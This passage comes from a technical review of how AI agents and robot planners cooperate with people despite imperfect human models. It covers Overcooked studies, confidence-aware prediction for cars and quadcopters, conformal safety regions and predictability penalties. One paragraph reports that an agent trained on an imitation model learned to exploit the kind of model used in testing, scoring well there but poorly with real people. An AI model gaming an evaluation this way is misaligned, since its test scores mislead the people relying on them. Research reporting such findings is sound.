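*Fictitious Co-Play*, a method introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), uses a larger population of self-play agents, including copies saved early in training so that some partners are unskilled. Other methods deliberately make the partners' habits differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced one of these, CoMeDi, and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring.

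Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, compared such populations with an imitation model. They also trained a generative model that produces new partners by blending the styles of recorded players. They recruited 80 people for one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives average team scores with standard errors.

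| What the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 ± 1.4 | 27.1 ± 1.5 |
| Maximum-entropy population (rewarded for variety) | 76.2 ± 1.9 | 64.0 ± 2.1 |
| Imitation model | 53.5 ± 1.4 | 85.3 ± 2.3 |
| Partners generated from the maximum-entropy population | 81.1 ± 2.0 | 88.3 ± 2.5 |
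| The same, adjusted towards human recordings | 91.1 ± 3.0 | 93.1 ± 3.2 |

In the harder kitchen, the imitation model was a better training partner than any of the three populations, but this was not true in Counter Circuit, where Carroll and colleagues had already found the model to be poor. Combining varied partners with human recordings gave the highest average in both kitchens, although its lead over the plain imitation model in the harder one was not significant (p = 0.426).

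Liang and colleagues also found that testing with a held-out human model can fail to reveal exploitation. In that test, the combined method did no better than the agent trained against the imitation model, but with real people in Counter Circuit it scored 91 to that agent's 54. They conclude that the agent trained against the imitation model had learned to exploit the kind of model used in the test, which made it worse at adapting to people. Using separate recordings for training and testing didn't prevent this, presumably because models built in the same way share errors.

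Other researchers disagree about how far to trust these tests. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) cites the 2019 study as evidence that agents' scores with a held-out model correlate well with their scores with people. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) objects that the imitation models stand in one place most of the time, perhaps because the recorded games ran too fast for people to react. Liang and colleagues' results are a strong reason to use such models only for early checks.

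### Has the gap narrowed?

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for partners with whom the agent does badly. They train a second program, the adversary, to pick partners from a generative model so as to maximize

`regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent`.

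If the adversary minimized the team's score, it would choose useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. It maximizes regret instead, and that partner produces none because it also scores nothing when paired with its own copy. The adversary isn't allowed to change the generative model, because it could then create partners that sabotage the game. In tests with 40 human participants, the resulting agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter, but their scores did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit.

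Carroll and colleagues proposed training one agent on many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) did this with self-play and reports higher cooperation scores with people than population training did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. It also trained the agent to predict the game's next state, which depends partly on what its partner does.

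The 73 participants each played with six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never practised in either kitchen and four of the others had. Its practice partners were no more varied than theirs. Its population averaged 0.299 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, compared with 0.429 for CoMeDi. The varied kitchens and the prediction task may therefore matter more than the variety of partners. None of the six agents had trained on human recordings, so the study doesn't show that varied kitchens can replace a human model.

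These studies show that agents have become better partners for people, but most compare one training method with another. A higher score with people doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between scores with simulated partners and scores with people, since both may have risen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which trained agents with varied, imperfect partners and tested them with 40 people, reports that scores with people were still generally lower than scores with other AI agents. It attributes this to differences in participants' experience with *Overcooked*.

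The benchmark may also be too easy. *OvercookedV2* (2025) calls the original game "inadequate" for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners, and introduces kitchens where players see only part of the room and the recipe changes. An agent that does well in the original kitchens may still cooperate badly when its partner has information it lacks.

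## Lowering confidence when a person departs from the prediction

The agents in the cooking game kept no running check on how well their model of human players described the person they were playing with. A robot can keep one, because each action it observes either fits the prediction or doesn't. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, call this running estimate model confidence. When it falls, the robot's prediction spreads over more possible movements, which normally makes the robot keep further away. (Fisac is also the first author of the two-level driving planner from the same year, which kept confidence fixed.)

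### How the estimate changes

The human-response model has the same form as in that planner. The probability of an action `u` in situation `x` is proportional to `exp(βQ(x, u))`, where `Q` is the action's value to the person. For someone walking to a known goal, `Q` is high if the step leaves little distance to go. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model predicts the person, whereas researchers have traditionally treated it as a measure of the person's rationality. If someone walks around a puddle that the robot can't see, β should be low because the model predicts their path badly, even though they are behaving sensibly.

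The robot holds a belief `b(β)`, which is a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each observed action, it applies Bayes' rule:

`new b(β) is proportional to P(observed u | x, β) × old b(β)`.

To predict where the person will go, the robot averages over its belief and applies the model one step at a time. Between observations it also evens out the belief slightly, so that older behaviour counts for less. The same update can apply to other unknowns, such as which of several destinations the person is heading for.

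### A driver who holds speed

The update can be applied to the earlier worked merge, where the car should go ahead only if the probability of yielding is above 0.909. Let `Q` be 1 for yielding and 0 for holding speed, and let β be either 3 or 0. If β is 3, the driver yields with probability e³/(e³ + 1), about 0.953. If β is 0, the probability is 0.5. The car starts with a belief of 0.95 that β is 3, so it predicts yielding with probability

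`0.95 × 0.953 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.93`.

The car prepares to merge, and the driver holds speed. A driver with β = 3 would do that with probability 0.047, and a driver with β = 0 with probability 0.5. The new belief in β = 3 is

`(0.95 × 0.047) / (0.95 × 0.047 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.64`.

| Observed so far | Belief in β = 3 | Predicted yielding | Predicted value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.93 | +2.3 |
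| Driver holds speed once | 0.64 | 0.79 | −13.0 |
| Driver holds speed twice | 0.15 | 0.57 | −37.7 |

A single surprise makes the car abort the merge. It would then have to see the driver yield three times in a row before merging looked worthwhile again.

However, predicted yielding cannot fall below 0.5 in this example, because zero confidence makes the two actions equally likely. A driver determined to keep the car out yields much less often than that. A low β indicates that the model predicts this driver poorly, but it doesn't show how the driver will actually behave. At these stakes, 0.5 is low enough to stop the merge. If the penalty for a failed merge were 5 points instead of 100, the threshold for merging would be one third, and the car would merge in front of this driver however low its confidence fell.

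### Sixteen walkers and a quadcopter

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadcopter crossing a room where somebody was walking. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed the recordings around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the planner that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 (almost no confidence) and one at 10 (high confidence).

In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about. The three planners did about equally well, so estimating confidence did not hurt performance when the model was right. In the second, people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The planner that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own goal sooner than both fixed planners, which came closer to the person. In the third, people visited two goals that the robot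 knew about and then returned to their starting point, which the robot did not have on its list. All three planners kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β finished several seconds faster.

These results support the idea that a robot can be cautious only when it needs to be. However, they come from slow movement in a small space. The quadcopter was limited to 0.25 m/s in each direction, and the person walked at about 1 m/s. The simulations used recordings of people, who therefore could not dodge the quadcopter or be startled by it. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a measured comparison.

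### What the safety certificate assumes

The method's probabilistic safety certificate combines a prediction of where the person will be with a worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path, for example because of wind. The planner widens the collision zone by that bound and rejects any point on a path if the person has more than a 1% chance of being inside the widened zone.

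The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the predicted probabilities. Inferring β reduces their error when the person does something unexpected, but can't eliminate it.

The 1% limit also applies to each moment rather than to the whole flight. To save computing time, the planner treats the risk at the worst moment as the risk of the path. If a path had ten moments with a 1% risk each, and the risks were independent, the total would be 9.6%. A person's positions from one moment to the next are closely related, so the real total would be lower but could still exceed 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

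Spreading a prediction out can also lower the probability it gives to each place. The quadcopter's flying area is 3.66 metres square, and the collision zone is 0.3 metres square before the planner widens it. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the chance of finding them in any one zone of that size would be only 0.67%, and the planner would accept every point. Widening the zone to about 0.37 metres would bring the chance back up to 1%. The paper doesn't explain why the low-confidence planner also came close to people near the coffee spill, but this effect may be part of the reason.

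For a merge, the most important assumption is that the person does not react to the robot. This is cautious, because the robot's plan never depends on anyone making way. But it also means that the quadcopter experiments provide no evidence about influence-aware planning, where the plan works only if the person responds.

### Confidence in how a driver responds

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to driving, using a model in which drivers react to the car. The car jointly estimates β and whether the driver is a follower, who adapts to the car's plan, or a leader, who expects the car to adapt.

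The estimate changes only a safety monitor that is separate from the car's planner. The planner works like the 2016 one and always treats the driver as a follower. The monitor computes an unsafe set of positions and speeds, from which the car might not avoid a collision within two seconds if the driver did the worst thing possible. When the other car reaches the edge of this set, a safety controller overrides the planner.

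If the monitor allows for every movement a driver could physically make, the set is so large that the car constantly abandons merges. Tian's monitor shrinks the set by leaving out movements that are very unlikely under the model. When β falls, all movements become about equally likely, and the set grows back to its full size. Low confidence therefore restores the worst case, which is a stronger response than spreading out the prediction, as the quadcopter planner does.

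Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated interactions for each kind of driver in each of two settings. The table's override rate measures how often the safety controller took over.

| Setting and simulated driver | Override rate, full unsafe set | Override rate, confidence-aware set | Improvement in the car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout, follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
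| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Highway, follows it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. The confidence-aware monitor intervened far less than the full monitor when drivers behaved as the model predicted, but became almost as cautious when drivers were distracted.

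Two further tests show that the monitor needs both β and a model in which drivers respond to the car. Without β, the monitor relied completely on the model's predictions, and the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. With β but a model in which drivers ignore the car, there were no collisions, but the override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7 instead of 4.7. That model did not predict that drivers would make room, so confidence stayed low when they did, and the car kept abandoning merges that would have worked.

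The 25% figure is good evidence that checking the model prevents crashes. The result of zero collisions is less certain, because only 40 of the interactions involved distracted drivers, and a true collision rate of 7% would produce no collisions in 40 attempts about one time in twenty. The distracted driver was also a fairly easy case, because that driver held the same steering and acceleration throughout, which made the mismatch detectable from the start. None of the three drivers followed the model's predictions at first and then refused to yield once the car moved in.

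Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real vehicles. The confidence-aware monitor flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the full monitor did, although human drivers still entered situations that the confidence-aware monitor would have prevented. The recorded drivers were responding to each other and not to an automated car, so the replay is a better measure of unnecessary caution than of safety.

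### Faster updates

Estimating β and predicting a person's future movement takes a lot of computation, which forced earlier robots to move slowly. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, March 2026) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 random samples, which a graphics processor runs in parallel. Each sample draws a goal and a value of β from the current belief and simulates one way the person might walk.

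For one person, this gives about 125 predictions a second. The paper reports a 300-fold speed-up over plain Python code on an ordinary processor, but the speed-up over compiled code on the same processor is about 29-fold (0.008 seconds instead of 0.229).

A wheeled robot then patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room at up to 1.1 m/s while people walked between changing goals. With five people, the system updated its predictions 11 times a second. Lu and colleagues report some "near-misses", which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They also saw people adjust their paths in response to the robot, a behaviour the model doesn't represent.

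At first the robot was too cautious around several people because the predictions covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This is a sensible way to get the robot moving, but it restores a confident assumption that is wrong the moment somebody sets off.

Faster computation also doesn't give the robot new evidence about the person. The camera in these experiments tracked people 30 times a second, so a system that predicts 125 times a second makes about four predictions for each new measurement. The robot can react sooner to unexpected behavior, but only after that behavior has started.

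### Switching between models

A robot can also switch between models of a person. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated car three models of another driver. The simplest assumes that the driver keeps the same speed and heading. The second assumes that the driver pursues goals but expects the car to carry on as it is. The third, like the 2016 model, assumes that the driver responds to the car's plan. Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third.

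At each step, the car estimates how much more reward a different model would bring and subtracts a penalty for computing time. It switches if the result is positive. In one scenario, the car wants to merge into a gap that is too small unless another driver yields. Only the third model predicts that the driver will yield, so the car uses it for the merge, then returns to a model that needs less computation. Over 30 starting positions in each of three scenarios, the cars that switched models earned rewards close to those of the best model with much less computation. When the penalty was high, the car switched late and lost reward.

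This method saves computation, but it doesn't detect a wrong model. Sripathy and colleagues assume that the more complex models lead to better plans on average, so the car switches to the model that predicts yielding when an error about yielding would do the most harm. If the real driver doesn't respond as that model predicts, the simple model would have been safer, because it predicts no gap and the car would have stayed in its lane. A falling β could trigger a switch from a model that predicts cooperation to one that doesn't.

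### Confidence earned before the merge

All of these methods evaluate the model on what the person has already done. Before a merge, the driver in the next lane has mostly kept to the lane and held a steady speed. Accommodating and stubborn drivers both do that on an open road, so this behaviour doesn't show which kind of driver it is. It still counts as evidence in a single β, because β measures how well the model predicts everything the driver does.

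In the worked example, suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.5 in β = 3 and follows the driver's ordinary behaviour for a while. At each observation, the driver does what the model predicts with probability 0.953 if β is 3 and 0.5 if β is 0. After 10 such observations, the belief is 0.998. If the car then starts to merge and the driver holds speed, the predicted probability of yielding drops only to 0.945. The planner still rates merging as worthwhile, and the car doesn't abort until the driver departs from the prediction a second time. After 20 ordinary observations, it takes five departures. The more ordinary driving the car has observed, the longer it takes to abort when the driver won't yield. Fisac's practice of discounting older observations limits this build-up, but recent lane-keeping is no more relevant than old lane-keeping to whether the driver will yield.

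The surprise may also be slow to appear. A driver who is going to brake holds speed too, until they have noticed the car and reacted. For a warning to be useful,

`time for the driver's reaction to show + time for confidence to fall + time to replan`

must be less than the time until the car can no longer pull back. Suppose that the car can pull back during the first 1.5 seconds, that a willing driver takes 1 second to react, and that the car makes ten observations a second. If one surprise is enough, the warning comes after about 1.1 seconds, in time. If five are needed, it comes after 1.5 seconds, and by the time the car has replanned it is too late.

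Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly a robot could learn that its model is wrong. They treat the robot's belief as a state that changes with each action the person takes, and search for the sequence of actions that brings it to a chosen level soonest. In their test, a robot in a simulated bookshop expects a person to walk to the door. β can be either 1 or 0, and the robot starts undecided between them. It observes the person about every 0.45 seconds. Even if the person's actions reveal the error as quickly as possible, the robot needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person starts, to become 90% sure that β is 0.

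These times are best cases, and detection could take longer with a real person. Detection was slowest in cramped corners, where someone with no interest in the door has to make the same first moves as someone heading for it. It was also slower when the robot started out trusting its model. The times are for a slow walker and an infrequent sensor, so they don't apply to a car. The finding about corners probably applies, because a driver boxed in by traffic has few ways to show their intent. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot must replan faster than its best detection time and should keep further away from people in confined places.

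### Starting low, probing and keeping a way out

One reply is to start with low confidence and raise it only when the driver's behaviour fits the model, which guards against an optimistic starting belief. If 30% of drivers had β = 0, instead of the 5% that the car assumed in the first example, drivers overall would yield 82% of the time and each immediate merge would lose about 10 points. A car that starts with a confidence of 0.5 predicts yielding with probability 0.73, so it waits and merges only after four observations in a row that fit the model.

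But if ordinary lane-keeping counts, the car collects those four observations in less than half a second, and starting with low confidence makes almost no difference. The low start is useful only if the car keeps a separate confidence for how this driver responds to the car's moves, and raises it only after observing such responses. Many drivers, however, will then have passed before the car has learned anything about how they respond.

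The car can get relevant evidence sooner by probing, as Sadigh's car did when it nudged towards a lane to find out whether a driver was attentive. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner that probes when it needs to. In the main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, who can move in different ways. In one simulated run, the person alternated between the two kinds of movement to hide which they were. When the car steered left, the person moved to block it, which revealed that they were a pedestrian. The car then passed safely on the other side.

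When a car tests a driver's response by edging towards the next lane, the movement has to be small enough to undo, which limits what the car can learn from it. A driver may ease off when the car drifts towards the line and still close the gap when it tries to change lanes. Only the driver's reaction counts as evidence about the driver, not the car's own movement.

The third reply is to keep an escape manoeuvre available until it is clear what the other person will do. Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with a simulated car turning left across the path of an oncoming car, whose driver might go straight on or turn. The planner builds a shared first stretch that is safe in both cases, followed by a separate continuation for each. It assumes that the driver's intention will be clear by the branching point. With a branching time of 0.33 seconds, chosen by rule of thumb, it often wasn't. When the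 planner started undecided, the average closest distance between the cars was −0.76 metres, which means that they overlapped. Bajcsy and colleagues then set the branching time to the longest that the planner could need to reach 90% confidence. The average rose to 0.55 metres, and the car still got about twice as close to its goal as one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. The distances varied widely between runs, so the average doesn't rule out individual collisions. The calculation also assumes that the driver will either go straight on or turn.

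The planner that Hu and colleagues propose combines probing with an escape. Its safety calculation includes the robot's future beliefs, so it accounts for how long the robot will take to revise them. It also allows for the person behaving deceptively, as long as their next action fits at least one type to which the robot already gives a minimum probability. The table gives the rates of failure, defined as a collision or leaving the road, over 1,000 simulated trials in a small version of the crossing that the researchers could solve almost exactly and a fuller version that they could solve only approximately.

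| Planner | Small version, limit holds | Small version, limit broken | Full version, limit holds | Full version, limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 40.7% | 62.5% |
| Ignores types that are currently unlikely | 3.1% | 3.7% | 31.2% | 51.3% |
| Guards against every type throughout | 0% | 0% | 22.3% | 8.1% |
| Includes future beliefs | 0% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 36.4% |

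While the limit holds, the planner that includes future beliefs is by far the best. In the small version it never failed, and it took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the planner that guards against everything. The failure rates in the full version are high because the simulated person was trying to cause a crash. When the person was just walking to a goal, the planner failed in 0.5% of trials.

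The limit requires the person to give some sign before doing anything dangerous, but a driver who behaves as the model predicts until the merge gives none. When the simulated person broke the limit in the full version, failures rose from 5.7% to 36.4%. The planner that guarded against every type failed in only 8.1% of those trials, but it collided, left the road or ran out of time in 84.4% of them. If a merging car may get no warning, it has to keep enough room to pull back even from a driver who has behaved exactly as predicted, and it will give up some merges that would have worked.

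## Keeping plans safe where the human model may be wrong

A planner that leaves a car enough room to pull back has to choose which responses to allow for. Allowing for everything another driver could physically do takes a lot of road, because a driver who can brake at 6 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s² could be anywhere along an 18-metre stretch after two seconds. The planner can save space by ignoring the least likely responses and guarding against the rest. Alternatively, it can keep to plans similar to those for which its predictions are reliable.

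### Guarding against every likely action

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs systems to cope with the worst case. Its most cautious prediction of a pedestrian's motion is the set of all places the person could reach in a given time. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) proposed a smaller region that is still more reliable than an ordinary probabilistic prediction when the human model is wrong. Bajcsy and colleagues developed the idea into a robust control framework for human motion prediction.

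Their framework trusts the model of the person only to rule out what is very unlikely. At each step, the predictor keeps

`every action whose probability under the model is at least a chosen threshold`

and treats all of these actions as equally possible. The planner then avoids every place the person could reach through some sequence of them. If the model rates an action at 0.6 when the truth is 0.3, the predicted region stays the same, because both figures are well above any sensible threshold.

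In their main example, a person walks towards one of two goals, and the model gives the person's heading a standard deviation of 45° around the direction of the goal. If the robot is sure of the goal, a threshold of 0.1 per radian keeps every heading within about 81° of that direction. A threshold of 0.01 keeps those within about 126°, which rules out little more than turning back.

The predictor also updates its belief about the person's goal as it predicts each future step. Several predicted steps towards the left-hand goal make the right-hand one less likely, so the predictor narrows the actions it allows from there. If it used the starting belief at every step, it would allow for a person who keeps switching between the two goals.

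This approach avoids a weakness of the confidence-based quadcopter planner, whose prediction could become so spread out that no single place reached the 1% limit. Here, any place the person can reach through likely actions stays in the region, however many other places they could reach.

In simulation and on a real robot, the framework led to safer plans than a probabilistic predictor with the same misspecified model. However, the robot makes less progress because it goes around places that the person probably won't enter. Guarding against every physically possible movement reduces progress much more, and in one scene it forced the robot to leave the area altogether.

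The threshold can decide whether the car merges. In the first worked example, the model's estimate of the chance that the driver would refuse to yield was either 0.35 or 0.05, when the true chance was 0.20. With a threshold of 0.01, the predictor keeps refusal in both cases, so the car waits and avoids the losses. With a threshold of 0.10, the predictor drops refusal whenever the estimate is 0.05. The car then merges as if yielding were certain and loses 12 points on average, as before. But the lower threshold also stops the car from merging in front of drivers who really do yield 95% of the time, because the framework, like the max-min planner, gives the worst remaining case full weight even if it is rare.

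No threshold helps if the model assigns almost no probability to something people actually do. The framework also predicts the person's movements independently of the robot's plan, so it can't represent a driver who speeds up because the robot car is edging over.

### Drawing the region from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of the region from the model's past errors instead of its own probabilities. For each recorded encounter, engineers measure the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual paths. With 99 recordings and a target of 90%, they use the 90th smallest of these errors as the radius of a tube around the next predicted path. The person will stay inside that tube with a probability of at least 90%. A poor model gets a wider tube, which leaves the planner less room but does not reduce safety.

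The planner keeps the car clear of the whole tube. As long as people ignore the car, this also prevents the optimizer's curse, where a search through many plans finds one that looks safe only because of a lucky error. The person walks the same path whichever plan the car picks, so if they stay inside the tube, every plan that avoids it is safe.

The guarantee requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling it in among them would not change any probabilities. This fails when people react to the car. Recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with an encounter in which the car accelerates. Making new recordings under the new plan doesn't solve this, because they give a new radius, which leads to another plan, and people respond differently again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning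 in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

### Paying for each change of plan

Their repair works in episodes. In each one, the car carries out a single fixed plan many times while engineers measure the prediction errors. They then set

`next radius = measured error quantile + the most that the change of plan could alter the person's path`.

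The last term depends on the new plan, which depends on the radius they are trying to calculate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get around this with a constant, κ, that multiplies two sensitivities. One is how far the person's path can move for a given change in the car's plan, and the other is how much the plan changes for a given change in the radius. If `q` is the measured quantile and `r` is the current radius, the next radius must satisfy

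`r_next = q + κ × |r_next − r|`.

When the measured errors are smaller than the current radius, the solution is

`r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)`.

If the current radius is 1.2 metres, the measured quantile is 0.6 metres and κ is 0.25, the next radius is (0.6 + 0.25 × 1.2) / 1.25 = 0.72 metres. Shrinking the radius by 0.48 metres can shift the person's path by at most 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12 metres, and the new radius covers the measured quantile plus that shift. Going straight to 0.6 metres would leave no allowance for how the person responds when the car passes closer. If the measured quantile is 0.6 metres again in the next episode, the radius falls to 0.624 metres.

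The rule also works in the other direction. If the measured quantile had been 1.5 metres, the next radius would have been 1.6 metres, slightly more than the measurement, because giving people more room also changes what they do.

In their tests, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage, with 95% confidence that each update achieves it. To allow for chance in the measurements, they use a stricter quantile than ordinary conformal prediction does. With 1,000 runs, this quantile is the 939th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th. By the same formula, a 90% target needs at least 150 runs of every plan, and a 99% target needs about 15,000. Even 99% coverage would be far too low for a manoeuvre that cars perform every day, so collecting enough data could be a serious obstacle on real roads.

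### A pedestrian who moves away

The first test simulates a car and a pedestrian. The model predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight at a constant speed, but the simulated pedestrian moves away when the car comes near. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues left this reaction out of the model on purpose. The car must stay at least 0.8 from the pedestrian, so it plans to stay at least 0.8 plus the radius away from the predicted path.

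| How the radius is set | Radius | How often the pedestrian stays in the tube |
|---|---|---|
| New measurements plus an allowance for the change of plan | Settles near 0.78 | Meets the 90% target |
| New measurements, no allowance | Changes each episode | Almost never in early episodes, recovers later |
| Old measurements throughout | About 0.54 | Almost never |

The stale radius of 0.54 let the car take a path that scored better on the planner's objective, so engineers who compared plans only by that score would have preferred this radius. It was too small because it was based on measurements of pedestrian behaviour under other conditions. One version used measurements from the first episode, and another used those from a pedestrian who did not react at all.

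The near-zero figures are for coverage, meaning how often the pedestrian stayed in the tube. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues counted separately how often the car kept its distance, so the figures don't mean that the car almost always hit the pedestrian. A plan that avoids the tube is safe if the pedestrian stays inside it. The stale radius loses that guarantee, but a pedestrian outside the tube isn't necessarily in danger, and one who has stepped away from the car may be safer than the model predicted.

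The pedestrian in this simulation always reacts by making room for the car. A driver who closes a gap during a merge also leaves the predicted tube, but moves towards the car. The simulation therefore tests the calculation, but not the error that would be dangerous in a merge.

### Quadcopters that all stayed safe

In the second test, one quadcopter flew among five others in a more detailed simulator, and each plan was run 200 times for the measurements. The radius started at 8 metres, and the first measured quantile was about 1.31 metres. With κ set to 0.6, the rule reduced the radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres. After five updates the radius was about 1.02 metres, and the quadcopter's score for progress towards its goal had risen from about 1.6 to 2.68.

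No method had a collision, including those that left out the allowance or never updated their measurements. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained together to avoid collisions, so a change in one quadcopter's plan hardly affected how the rest behaved. They measured safety in only 100 further runs per episode, so the true failure rate could still be a few per cent.

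In this test, the method that used the allowance ended with a smaller radius than the stale 1.31 metres and made more progress, so the allowance need not make a robot overly cautious. The test doesn't show that the allowance prevents collisions. In the pedestrian simulation, the stale radius was smaller than the method's. A radius based on old measurements can therefore be too small or too large, depending on how the others react.

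The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopters' radius settled at a κ of 0.6, which is encouraging but outside the range the proof covers.

### When a small change flips the response

The method depends on bounded sensitivity, which means that a small change in the car's plan causes at most a proportionately small change in the person's path. Engineers must also know the proportion. This assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian who drifts a little further away as a car comes closer, but a driver deciding whether to yield can react much more sharply. Suppose a car edging 10 centimetres further into the lane makes the driver accelerate at 1 m/s² instead of braking at 1 m/s². After three seconds, the two responses are 9 metres apart, which is 90 metres per metre of change in the plan. If the driver switches at an exact point, an arbitrarily small movement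 can trigger the switch, so no finite bound exists.

Engineers can estimate the sensitivity from data instead of deriving it, but then the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. If every driver in the data responded smoothly to the plans tested, the estimate would miss the switch.

The method also needs a starting radius that is known to be safe, and it assumes that people respond to a given plan in the same way throughout. In the experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers' responses changed because they learned to get around the car. The car also follows each plan to the end without adjusting to what it observes. Replanning during a merge would usually make the car safer, but the proof doesn't cover it.

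Some shifts are easier to handle because the car can detect them before it plans. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study behaviour that varies with something observable, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative model to produce artificial recordings for the current conditions, calculate a conformal region from those recordings, and widen it in case they are inaccurate. In their simulations, this led to fewer safety violations than a region based on the original training data. The car cannot detect the shift caused by its own merge before planning, because that shift depends on which merge the planner picks.

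### Driving as the model expects

Widening the region leaves the planner free to choose any plan that avoids it. The planner can also limit distribution shift by avoiding plans that differ greatly from the human driving from which the model learned. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, have the model predict the car itself along with everybody else. The planner then minimizes

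`usual cost of the plan + λ × distance between the plan and the model's prediction of the car`.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A higher λ makes the car drive more as the model predicts. If other drivers expect similar behavior, they will find the car easier to anticipate.

Chiva Gil and colleagues tested the planner in four scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, with 30 runs for each setting. The table gives the share of runs with a collision and the average distance the car covered.

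| Scene | No penalty | λ = 75 | λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 1 | 43.3%, 74.5 m | 0%, 68.4 m | 0%, 55.8 m |
| Crossing 2 | 86.6%, 75.8 m | 0%, 55.4 m | 23.3%, 37.5 m |
| Intersection | 26.6%, 69.7 m | 0%, 72.7 m | 0%, 71.9 m |
| Emergency | 53.3%, 61.4 m | 0%, 68.9 m | 0%, 60.1 m |

The car collided in 63 of 120 runs without the penalty and never with the moderate penalty, which also let it get further in two scenes. Chiva Gil and colleagues think that the unpenalized car created unfamiliar situations, in which the model wrongly predicted that other vehicles would yield. Their evidence is that the penalty brought the car closer to the path the human driver had taken in the recording.

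But the other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. Their drivers had originally reacted to the human driver, so a car that stays close to the human's path will usually avoid collisions even if its predictions are poor. The replay also makes the unpenalized car look worse than it might be on a road, where some drivers would have braked. The collision figures are good evidence that imitating people is safe in traffic recorded around people, but weaker evidence that the predictions improved.

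More predictability was not always better. In the second crossing, the car with the heavier penalty collided in 7 of 30 runs and covered only half the distance of the unpenalized car. This may be because the penalty outweighed the cost term for coming close to other vehicles.

A simpler simulation shows the problem with a heavy penalty. A robot has to reach one of two goals, but an observer starts out 70% sure that it is heading for the other one. With a high λ, the robot never reaches its goal. It moves roughly as the observer expects, which makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal. Turning towards the right one then becomes even more surprising and so incurs a larger penalty.

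### A trust region around each manoeuvre

In *INTERACT* (September 2026), Distelzweig, Look and colleagues keep a plan close to the one for which the model made its prediction, whether or not a human driver would have chosen it. Their planner starts with five rough four-second plans, called anchors, which it builds by combining lanes on the map with different target speeds. It picks a varied set. For example, one anchor might change lanes early and another might stay in lane and slow down. A prediction model then calculates how the surrounding vehicles would respond to each anchor.

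Next, the planner improves every anchor separately. It generates 24 variations, keeps the best six, generates 24 more based on those, and continues for ten rounds. It scores all of them against the response that the model predicted for the original anchor:

`objective = driving score − λ × average distance from the anchor`.

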